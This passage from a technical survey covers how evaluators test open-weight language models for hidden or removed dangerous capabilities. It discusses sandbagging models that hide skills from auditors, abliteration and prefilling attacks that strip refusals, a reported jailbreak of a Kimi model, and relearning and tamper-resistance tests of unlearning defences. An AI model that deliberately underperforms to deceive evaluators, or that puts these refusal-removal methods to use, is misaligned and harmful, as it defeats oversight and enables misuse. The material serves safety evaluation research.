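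In later analysis, Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging models to stop refusing and saw no improvement, because the models had been giving a weaker model's wrong answers rather than refusing. Abliteration would probably fail on them for the same reason. Taylor and colleagues also note that shallow unlearning could produce hidden underperformance by accident. So a red team that removes refusal and still gets wrong answers has not shown that the knowledge is gone.

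The game was harder than ordinary red-teaming in one respect, because testers could also lose by accusing an honest model. Both sandbagging models also came from the same base model and had been trained directly to hide their capabilities, so one correct verdict in five is not a general success rate. But the testers were competent and well equipped, and they still judged a model honest when training it on a single example revealed that it was sandbagging.

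#### When a failed method starts to work

In 2025, Hofstätter and co-authors' benchmark, The Elicitation Game, compared elicitation techniques on password-locked models and models with circuit-breaking, a defence that diverts the activations from their usual course. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities in this benchmark, but steering, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction, failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

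Le and colleagues then overturned part of this verdict on the benchmark's own released models. Their method also changes the activations, but it sets them to a particular value along the chosen direction instead of adding a push. With the password withheld on the multiple-choice questions, it recovered the following shares of the gap between locked and unlocked performance:

| Password-locked model | Share of the gap recovered |
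|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 99% |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% |

On eleven password-locked models that they built, ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94% to 101% and matched fine-tuning. Adding random noise, another published technique, failed on all eleven.

They attribute the difference to a threshold. In one small Qwen model, the value along the relevant direction was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero moved it only 29% of the way and recovered 26% of the lost accuracy. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that the model had little hidden capability.

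The new method needs a few paired examples of the model performing honestly and holding back. For the password-locked models, the honest examples came from using the password, so an attacker would need another source. However, examples from school science questions were enough to unlock answers on WMDP. The method failed on circuit-broken models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports another way to reveal planted capabilities, by intervening on selected attention heads, the components that carry information between words. It still describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

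A kind of attack that had failed on the benchmark's models began to work between 2025 and 2026, although the models had not changed. A red-team result on public weights can therefore go out of date, by which time the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

### Defences against fine-tuning and attacks that need none

Some developers try to make safety training survive hostile fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether two such defences also resist attackers who do no training:

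- TAR simulates hostile fine-tuning during the model's own training, then adjusts the weights so that the attacked model still prefers to refuse.
- SEAM arranges the weights so that learning harmful material and keeping ordinary skills pull in opposite directions. Anyone who fine-tunes the model on harmful data should damage its general ability.

Kuo and colleagues applied both defences to small Llama models and, in further tests, to Qwen and Gemma models. One attack prefilled the model's response with a fixed, agreeable opening. The other, abliteration, relies on an earlier finding that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. It estimates that direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights to remove it.

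The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer, as judged by another language model, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None added | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
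| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None added | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

After abliteration, SEAM was not much safer than the model with no added defence. TAR seems to have done better, but how much better is unclear because the paper's figures differ. For the same full search on HarmBench, the paper gives 33% in its main comparison and 77% in its analysis of attack budgets. On AdvBench, the two figures are 62% and 68%. TAR also reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic test, from 68.0% to 47.4%, so some of its resistance may come from general damage to the model.

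These percentages count a request as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful response. That is generous to an attacker, who might not recognise the best response. Kuo and colleagues also tried smaller budgets, and the SEAM results on BeaverTails show how much a red team's finding can depend on its effort. One version chosen at random succeeded on 4% of requests, five on 16% and twenty on 39%, compared with 73% for the full search. Skill also helped, as a single version picked for its performance on a separate set of requests succeeded on 58%, more than twenty random ones.

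TAR and SEAM mainly guard against attackers who follow the gradient step by step towards harmful behaviour. Abliteration edits the weights directly, like the attacker who changed one weight by hand in the two-parameter example from Rosati and colleagues. A model that passes a fine-tuning test can therefore still fail a test without fine-tuning, so a developer has to run both.

The study provides less evidence about models whose developers removed knowledge. Both defences try to preserve refusal in a model that already knows the material, and the judge decided whether an answer was harmful, not whether the instructions would work. If a developer had successfully removed the knowledge, abliteration should produce a model that complies with harmful requests but gives bad advice.

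As a partial remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART simulates abliteration at each layer, finds the layer where the edit most helps the model produce harmful answers, and adjusts the weights so that the edited model is worse at producing them. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART reduced abliteration's success on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%. The drop was smaller when ART was added to other defenses, from 80% to 64% with SEAM and from 76% to 55% with TAR. With ART alone, the Gemma model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

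On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ART alone lowered abliteration's success rate by 34 percentage points but left fine-tuning as effective as before. With TAR and ART combined, abliteration still succeeded on 67% of requests and fine-tuning on 43%. The abliteration attack tested was much like the one ART had trained against, so a different edit might succeed more often. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open models will require removing harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal.

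### The spread of refusal removal in 2026

Attackers don't need to perform abliteration themselves, because other people publish abliterated models. In May 2026, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 of them on the hosting site Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* later reported more than 8,000 models listed under the search term "abliterated".

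Such counts include many copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face more systematically and used a language model to classify 17,727 candidates. It identified 12,360 repositories associated with removing safeguards, by abliteration or other means. Only 3,471 held original uncensored models, while 8,164 held compressed versions, which need less powerful hardware and so make the hardware barrier described earlier less reassuring. An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models, but it used a different method, so the two totals don't measure growth.

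Removing safeguards has also become easy. In an investigation republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Financial Times used a free program called Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Heretic's creator said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. By his figures, people had used the program to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

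*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found public versions with refusal removed for nine of the ten base models it studied, and its author then published such versions of the tenth. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that abliterated models had almost no guardrails in a pilot benchmark of terrorist misuse.

Reviewers should therefore give refusals almost no weight in an inability argument for an open release. If a model is popular, it is safest to assume that a copy that never refuses will be available within days. Red teams should start with such a copy and test whether its answers are any good. Otherwise, they may spend most of their time getting past refusals that attackers can avoid.

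### What red teams find that benchmarks miss

Despite its weaknesses, red-teaming can come closer to testing the real danger than multiple-choice questions can. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no benchmark that pairs realistic high-risk requests with expert answers, but specialist red-teamers can work on such requests in private. They can ask follow-up questions, give the model tools, and judge whether its advice would help someone whose experiment had gone wrong.

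Some capabilities show only in realistic tasks. Oak, the second sandbagging model in the auditing game, underperformed only on hacking exercises in which it used software tools, and only when the tool descriptions had their usual formatting. Multiple-choice questions would not have exposed it. The testers grew suspicious of Oak after different prompts raised its score on those exercises by 8 percentage points. After the game, training Oak on one demonstration raised the score by about 35 points.

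Open-ended testing can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. CBS News describes a week-long test in which the security company Mindgard interfered with the system instructions of a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot and persuaded the model that it was in a secure test environment. The model then gave information about bioweapons and other attacks. When it still declined some requests, it wrote instructions for a second assistant with fewer limits that gave more detailed answers. This is Mindgard's own account, and detailed answers can be wrong, so specialists would need to check them before a safety case could use them as evidence of capability.

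Developers can make a failed red team more informative by borrowing the method of Greenblatt and colleagues. They can plant a harmless hidden skill in a copy of the model and check whether the same testers find it with the same time and access. If the testers miss it, their failure to find a dangerous skill is little evidence that the model lacks one. If they find it, this is better evidence of their competence, although a planted skill may be easier to find than knowledge that survived unlearning. A reviewer would still need separate evidence about fine-tuning, since the testers who had 160 person-hours for the five models missed Cedar, which a single training example then exposed.

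## Relearning resistance: removed facts do not return when related facts are taught

Suppose a developer has tried to remove a hundred unrelated facts from a model. An evaluator fine-tunes the model on eighty of them and then tests it on the other twenty. The training data doesn't reveal those twenty, so if the model now answers correctly, its weights must still have held them after the removal. If it still does no better than chance, the facts may be gone.

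The test works because unlearning tends to hide many facts at once. Training the model on the eighty facts gets it to answer questions on the subject again, and whatever blocked those answers probably also blocked answers about the other twenty.

Tamper resistance measures how much effort an attacker needs to give a model a dangerous capability, and the attacker may train on the dangerous material itself. A model that never held a fact can fail this test if someone can teach it the fact quickly. The same model should pass a relearning test, because the evaluator never teaches it the facts being tested.

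### How Deeb and Roger split the facts

Deeb and Roger built the standard version of this test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They define removal by asking what the weights would look like if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact would end up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. With θ for the weights before unlearning, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the answer, removal requires

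I(U(θ); Y) = 0

This avoids the earlier problem of a decoder that already contains virology knowledge, because the answer to a single question varies and no decoder can contain it in advance. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by an attack they call retraining on T:

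1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another.
2. Split them at random into five groups of 157. Four groups form the training set T, and the fifth is the held-out set V.
3. Unlearn all five groups, using plain statements of the facts.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, now written as multiple-choice questions. Make up to six passes over the data, try six learning rates and keep the best result.
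5. Measure accuracy on V. Repeat with another choice of V and average the two.

Facts that are independent enough are hard to find. After the researchers aggressively filtered out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, only 785 of the WMDP benchmark's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions remained. They also used questions from MMLU and a set of twentieth-century events and their years.

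They summarise the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training)

One study applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the model's loss on the text to forget while lowering it on the text to keep. Each method was limited to a strength that reduced accuracy on the knowledge to keep by no more than 5%. Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on facts from the model's original training. Accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the knowledge to keep to 25%, the level of random guessing.

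The recovery rate overstates how much knowledge survived because it counts lucky guesses. A model with none of this knowledge will still score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 36% if the original model scores 70%. Subtracting the score of a model that never learned the facts is more informative.

### A worked example with invented birthdays

Deeb and Roger also tested whether retraining could recover knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They invented names and birth years and taught them to a model by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then made the model unlearn some of the birth years by training only the second half. The first half didn't change, so the facts were still in the weights.

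After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35%, while accuracy on birthdays the model was supposed to keep was 82%. Training on some of the forgotten birthdays brought accuracy on the held-out forgotten birthdays back to 83%. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same kind of training.

Taking 98% as full knowledge and 31.2% as none, the share of the knowledge that the model showed was

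before retraining: (35 − 31.2) / (98 − 31.2) ≈ 6%

after retraining: (83 − 31.2) / (98 − 31.2) ≈ 78%

An evaluator who looked only at the first figure would have concluded that the birthdays were almost gone.

They designed this as a hard case, since the model had to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Retraining could still miss knowledge if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering one fact would not uncover the rest. They acknowledge that passing their test therefore does not guarantee removal.

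Unlearning succeeded only once, on the birthdays. When the researchers taught and unlearned them in the ordinary way, gradient difference and training on wrong answers both had recovery rates below 35%, roughly what a model without the facts would get. An earlier version of the experiment found the opposite, but its dataset gave some names two different birthdays, and fixing this changed the result. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, concludes that facts added by late fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look better than it is.

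A commenter on the post suggested that random birthdays are easy to unlearn because each stands alone, so retraining on some has no effect on the others. Roger replied that the years of historical events seem almost as isolated, yet the model recovered those. This evidence comes from one dataset, but it is a good reason for a safety case to test facts from the model's original training.

### Recovery from harmless text

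Two other papers from 2024 showed that attackers don't need a sample of the forgotten facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) wanted to distinguish recovering forgotten facts from learning them anew, since earlier attacks had often trained on text that contained the answers. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, which they checked did not directly answer any test question.

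They then asked Zephyr-7B 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 scored its replies from 1 to 10. Unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, lowered the average score from 5.92 to 1.67. Fine-tuning on the background paragraphs then raised it to 5.2. Some of this gain may come from fluent writing about general biology, because the scores measure how relevant a reply is, not whether it is correct, and the researchers didn't run the same attack on a model that had never known the material.

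Their experiment with lists of names is cleaner. They trained a model on lists in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared. After 17 training steps, the success rate depended on how often the original data had contained the pair:

| Times the pair appeared | Tests in which the model produced it again |
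|---|---|
| 7 | 100% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0% |

The choice of training text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, a list of women's names in 20% of tests, and gibberish in 9%. An evaluator who recovers nothing after fine-tuning on loosely related text may therefore have picked the wrong text. The format of the test can also hide a recovery. After relearning, a model unlearned with RMU could again answer multiple-choice questions on the subject but still could not complete sentences about it.

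In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) needed only ten examples, all from the text that unlearning was meant to preserve, which by design does not overlap with the hazardous material. They compared RMU and NPO with DPO, a common safety-training method, which they used to train the model to refuse hazardous questions. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

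| Method | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Ten harmless examples cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions, so nearly all of this knowledge must have survived. The RMU model recovered more completely than the refusal-trained model, even though RMU, unlike refusal training, is meant to remove knowledge. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully. Łucki and colleagues accept that further training can always teach a model dangerous knowledge, but they argue that these models regained it disproportionately fast.

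### Methods designed to resist relearning

By 2026, the best unlearning methods did far better on the same kind of test. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues first explain why the older methods fail. They ran a model on the text to forget and sorted the directions in its activations by how much the activations varied along each one. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. These dominant directions probably reflect features that many texts share, such as topic and sentence structure, while the many minor ones reflect details of particular texts.

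Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining reversed those changes most easily, often by more than 90%. Under simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive that after t steps of retraining,

share of the change reversed along component k ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·t)

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one component in 10 steps, it needs 1,000 steps to do the same along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

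Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so training acts mostly on the minor ones. It works best when combined with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions, and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), from 2025, filters the dominant components out of the weight updates.

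They repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B. In each pair of figures in this table, the first is accuracy after unlearning and the second is accuracy on held-out questions after the attack.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 25.9 → 66.7 | 23.9 → 57.1 | 27.9 → 63.4 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
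| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.2 → 28.5 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

With MCU, the biology score after the attack was close to chance, and general accuracy on MMLU fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. CIR already achieved most of the improvement over NPO and RMU, and SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity.

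The differences among the last three rows are small given how few questions the test has. The biology set has 144 questions and the attack holds out a fifth of them, about 29, so the 3.3 points between CIR alone and CIR with MCU amount to roughly one question. Adding MCU also lowered post-attack scores for versions of Gemma and Qwen, which makes a real effect more likely. The 40-point gap between MCU and NPO is much too large to be due to chance in which questions were held out.

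Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack in which someone with the original model trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal activations on T. The unlearned model's biology score rose only from 23.9% to 28.0%, while the score of a model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 35.1% to 64.7%. Nobody with the original model would need this attack, but it is a useful way to look for leftover knowledge. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or the effect of compressing the model.

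It is less clear that MCU removes the facts. The formula above predicts only that retraining undoes changes to minor components slowly, so enough retraining might still undo them. The paper also argues that even long retraining on related text would not reliably restore these components, because different texts push them in different directions. That is a reason to expect this attack to fail, but another attack might still recover the facts.

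### Why the test needs a never-trained reference

In the results above, the NPO model scored 66.7% on biology after the attack, higher than the original model's 64.0% before unlearning. Restoring old knowledge can't easily explain a score above the original. Some of the gain probably came from learning the test format, a known problem with WMDP. The facts in T may also have helped with those in V, despite the effort to keep them independent. And a model with general biology knowledge may work out some answers once training has focused it on the subject.

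All of these would raise the score of a model that had never seen the hazardous material. Running the same attack on such a model, the never-trained reference, measures their effect. For invented facts, such as the birthdays, the reference can be a copy of the model from before the researchers taught it the facts. For real facts, it has to be a comparable model trained on filtered data. The reference should know as much about neighbouring subjects as the released model does, or the released model's ordinary biology knowledge will be mistaken for hazardous knowledge that survived removal. Xiao and colleagues don't report such a reference, so nobody can tell whether a model without the facts would also have scored 26.4%.

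Deeb and Roger make a similar point about relearning time, an older measure that counts the training steps needed to restore a capability. If a model recovers in 200 steps, the number alone cannot show whether the knowledge was hidden or the model learned it from scratch. A reference makes the number interpretable. Let C(model, ℓ) be the cost of the cheapest attack that brings a model up to accuracy ℓ, in steps, tokens or computing time. Then the cost ratio is

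R = C(released model, ℓ) / C(never-trained reference, ℓ)

with the same attacks and data for both models. If R is close to 1, the released model gives an attacker no head start, which is what removal means. If R is far below 1, the developer has only suppressed the capability. If R is well above 1, the model learns the material more slowly than one that never knew it. Missing facts cannot explain that, so something must be obstructing the training.

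R can depend heavily on the attack. In the BERT-Tiny experiment described earlier, R was about 3.7 before the attention weights were rescaled and 0.33 after. R will be too high if an evaluator searches for fast attacks only on the reference model, and too low if they search only on the released model, so both models need an equally thorough search.

The training data matter as much as the attack. If the data contain the tested facts, both models can learn them, and R measures the unlearned model's head start. If the data exclude those facts, the reference may never reach the target accuracy. In the birthday experiment, the unlearned model reached 83%, while the reference never got above 31.2%. As far as anyone could tell, no amount of training would have brought the reference to 83%, so R was zero. Recovery of held-out facts is therefore strong evidence that they were suppressed rather than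 removed.

### Two hard cases

A model might truly lose facts but relearn them quickly when taught. A commenter on Roger's post imagined perfectly cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The cut might leave a hole of exactly the right shape, so that the model would relearn the facts after a little fine-tuning on the books. The commenter worried that the test would wrongly fail such a model.

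Roger doubted that failing a model with such a precise gap in its knowledge would be a mistake, because the gap itself might preserve the information. For example, if a developer had replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker who noticed could recover the truth by reversing the answers. If held-out facts return when the training data don't contain them, the gap preserved the information and the model should fail the test.

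But a model may also learn the dangerous facts quickly after they have been removed, because knowing a lot of ordinary biology makes new biology easy to learn. Suppose that teaching the facts takes 100 steps, both for this model and for a reference model that was never trained on them, and that held-out facts never return. The model passes the relearning test with R equal to 1, yet anyone who has the dangerous text can teach it the facts in a few minutes.

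A model can keep the facts but train slowly. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how to build such a model in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Their method, SpecDef, changes some of the model's weight matrices so that they stretch inputs much more in the directions they already stretch most. It then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. The change makes the loss much steeper in some directions, so an attacker has to take tiny steps to keep training stable. They applied SpecDef to a model unlearned with a method called ELM. Without SpecDef, a relearning attack had raised the ELM model's score on WMDP biology from 20% to over 60% within 120 steps. The score rose so quickly that the model had probably kept much of the knowledge.

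SpecDef could make a model that still has the facts look safer than the one that lost them. An evaluator using ordinary fine-tuning could find that the held-out facts don't return and that R is far above 1. But Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo this kind of slowdown in training, using resources that grow only in proportion to the model's size. An attacker might also bring out the facts without any training, for example by editing the activations.

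Training at a low learning rate can also mislead an evaluator. In the same study, a model protected with TAR, a defence that simulates hostile fine-tuning, scored only 31% after 510 steps at a low learning rate, but 64% after about 66 steps at ten times that rate. Deeb and Roger found something similar with RepNoise, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Once they had searched a wide enough range of learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

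Roger thinks that trying to make a model resist fine-tuning is hopeless against a capable attacker who has the weights, and that the relearning test depends on this. He warns that if a developer ever succeeded, a model could keep dangerous knowledge that only a secret password unlocks and still pass the test.

When weights are public, a model that keeps the facts is more dangerous than one that has lost them. An attacker who knows no virology and has no dangerous text can extract the facts from the first model with one successful trick, then share the facts or the trick with everyone. That attacker can't get the facts from the second model. Someone who already has the dangerous text can train the second model on it, but they could train any comparable model just as easily, so publishing this one adds little to the risk.

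Removing facts from a model doesn't ensure that it stays incapable after fine-tuning, which an inability argument requires. Someone could still train the model on the relevant text, much of which may be in published papers. The relearning test also covers only facts that an evaluator can split into independent parts. Deeb and Roger say this would be hard for a capability such as coding, and troubleshooting a failed experiment is probably similar. If a model passes the test with a reference and a wide range of attacks, the developer has good evidence that the tested facts are gone. To estimate what an attacker could do with the model, the developer still has to fine-tune it on the dangerous material and measure the resources this takes.

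## Tamper resistance: the capability stays expensive to restore by fine-tuning

A tamper-resistance test, unlike a relearning test, lets the attacker fine-tune on anything, including the dangerous text itself, and measures how much effort the attacker needs to raise the capability to a set level.

### Capability as a function of the attack budget

Let s(A) be the score on the dangerous task that the model reaches after an attack A on the released weights. The criterion is a curve:

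C(B) = the maximum of s(A) over all attacks A that cost no more than B

where B is the attack budget. The curve never falls as B grows, because an attacker with more money can still choose a cheap attack. The recovery cost for a threshold ℓ is the smallest B at which C(B) reaches ℓ. Since an evaluator tries only some of the possible attacks, the true recovery cost may be lower than the measured one.

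A claim that a safeguard withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning describes one point on a measured curve. To interpret it, a reviewer needs to know:

- the data, including how many distinct examples the attacker had and how many were harmful
- the number of steps, and how many examples or tokens each step processed
- the optimiser, and the learning rates and schedules that the evaluator searched
- whether the attacker trained all the weights or only some of them
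- the score that counts as recovery, and how much general ability the attacked model had to keep.

Step counts alone can be a misleading measure of a fine-tuning attack's strength. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests a defence with 2,000 steps of four examples each, drawn from 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, use 3,375 steps of eight examples each, all harmful. The second attack has less than twice as many steps, but it trains on about 17 times as many harmful examples, counting repeats (27,000 against 1,600).

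### How TAR trains against simulated attackers

Much of the debate about tamper resistance concerns TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), one of the defences that Kuo and colleagues attacked with abliteration. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, train a model as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. It doesn't need to resist tampering.
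2. Run a simulated attack on the current weights, consisting of 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. Measure how well the attacked model still fails at the dangerous subject.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the attacked model would fail more completely, while a second loss preserves performance on harmless text.
5. Repeat with other simulated attacks. The versions that restrict biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge used 750 rounds.

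In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where E averages over the simulated attacks, L_TR is low when the attacked model still fails, L_retain is low when harmless abilities survive, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

In step 4, TAR treats the attack as a fixed displacement d from the original weights θ. It calculates the gradient at the attacked weights, θ + d, and applies it to θ. An exact version would also account for how a change in θ alters each of the 64 attack steps, which takes a lot of computation.

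The choice of L_TR also matters. Earlier work tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. They got better results by rewarding entropy, which is highest when the model assigns the same probability to every possible next word. With enough training, the simulated attacker then failed at all 64 steps.

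They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%:

| Subject | No defence | RMU, average after attack | TAR, average after attack | TAR, best single attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 68% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 38% |
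| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 36% |

The paper emphasises average results, but an attacker would use the best attack. On biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model at 30% or below, while six brought it above 50%, and one of those recovered nearly all of the lost capability. Since C(B) is a maximum, TAR had already failed on biology in its own paper. It held up better on the other two subjects, though the best attacks recovered about half the gap between guessing and the undefended model's score.

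Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against attacks that train only a small set of weights and against attacks with some learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks. They expected later work to fix these weaknesses easily. TAR also lowered accuracy on the unrelated parts of MMLU by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

TAR's main claim became weaker between versions of the paper. The first version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, and reported attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The published version claims hundreds of steps. The average biology score after attack also rose from 31.3% to 35.2%, and competing methods' scores rose too, so the later set of attacks was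 probably stronger. The first version called tamper resistance "a tractable problem", while the published abstract says that progress is possible.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the original conclusions no longer held when Qi's team repeated the attacks with other random seeds, or changed the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the fine-tuning data. Most of these changes require no extra resources, so the original tests had underestimated what an attacker could do with the same budget.

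The learning rate alone can reverse a verdict. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, whose result for TAR at a low learning rate came up earlier, ran the same comparison on a range of defences. The table gives the number of steps that fine-tuning took to bring Llama-3.1-8B above 60% on WMDP's biology questions. Where it never got there, the table gives the score after 510 steps:

| Defence | Before attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
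|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | (46%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

An evaluator who used only the lowest learning rate would have passed all four defences. Trying the attack on the undefended model first would not have revealed the problem, because the attack succeeded on that model in 93 steps. With a better learning rate, the model defended with TAR takes the longest to recover the capability, but it needs only 66 steps.

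Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested many unlearned models against five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds that alter the activations or weights. Fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. A few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences in how well models resisted the eleven attacks. The success of tampering attacks also gave a conservative estimate of how well prompt-based attacks outside the test would work. If this holds generally, developers can use strong tampering tests to help estimate the risk from prompts that the red team never tried.

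### TamperBench and the search for the best attack

TamperBench, a toolkit released in February 2026, automates the search for the best attack settings. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used it to run nine attacks on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. The toolkit tried 40 sets of training options for each combination of model and attack. An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

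The researchers kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search can produce a model that complies with every request but is useless. In one case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped from 59% to 18%.

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after its most effective attack. The strongest method was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests written as jailbreaks. It averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less hardware because it trains only a small set of added weights. It still averaged 0.81, so an attacker loses very little by using it.

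TAR did best of the five added defences, reducing the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored 45%. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Published checkpoints might be unrepresentative, so Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four of the defences changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

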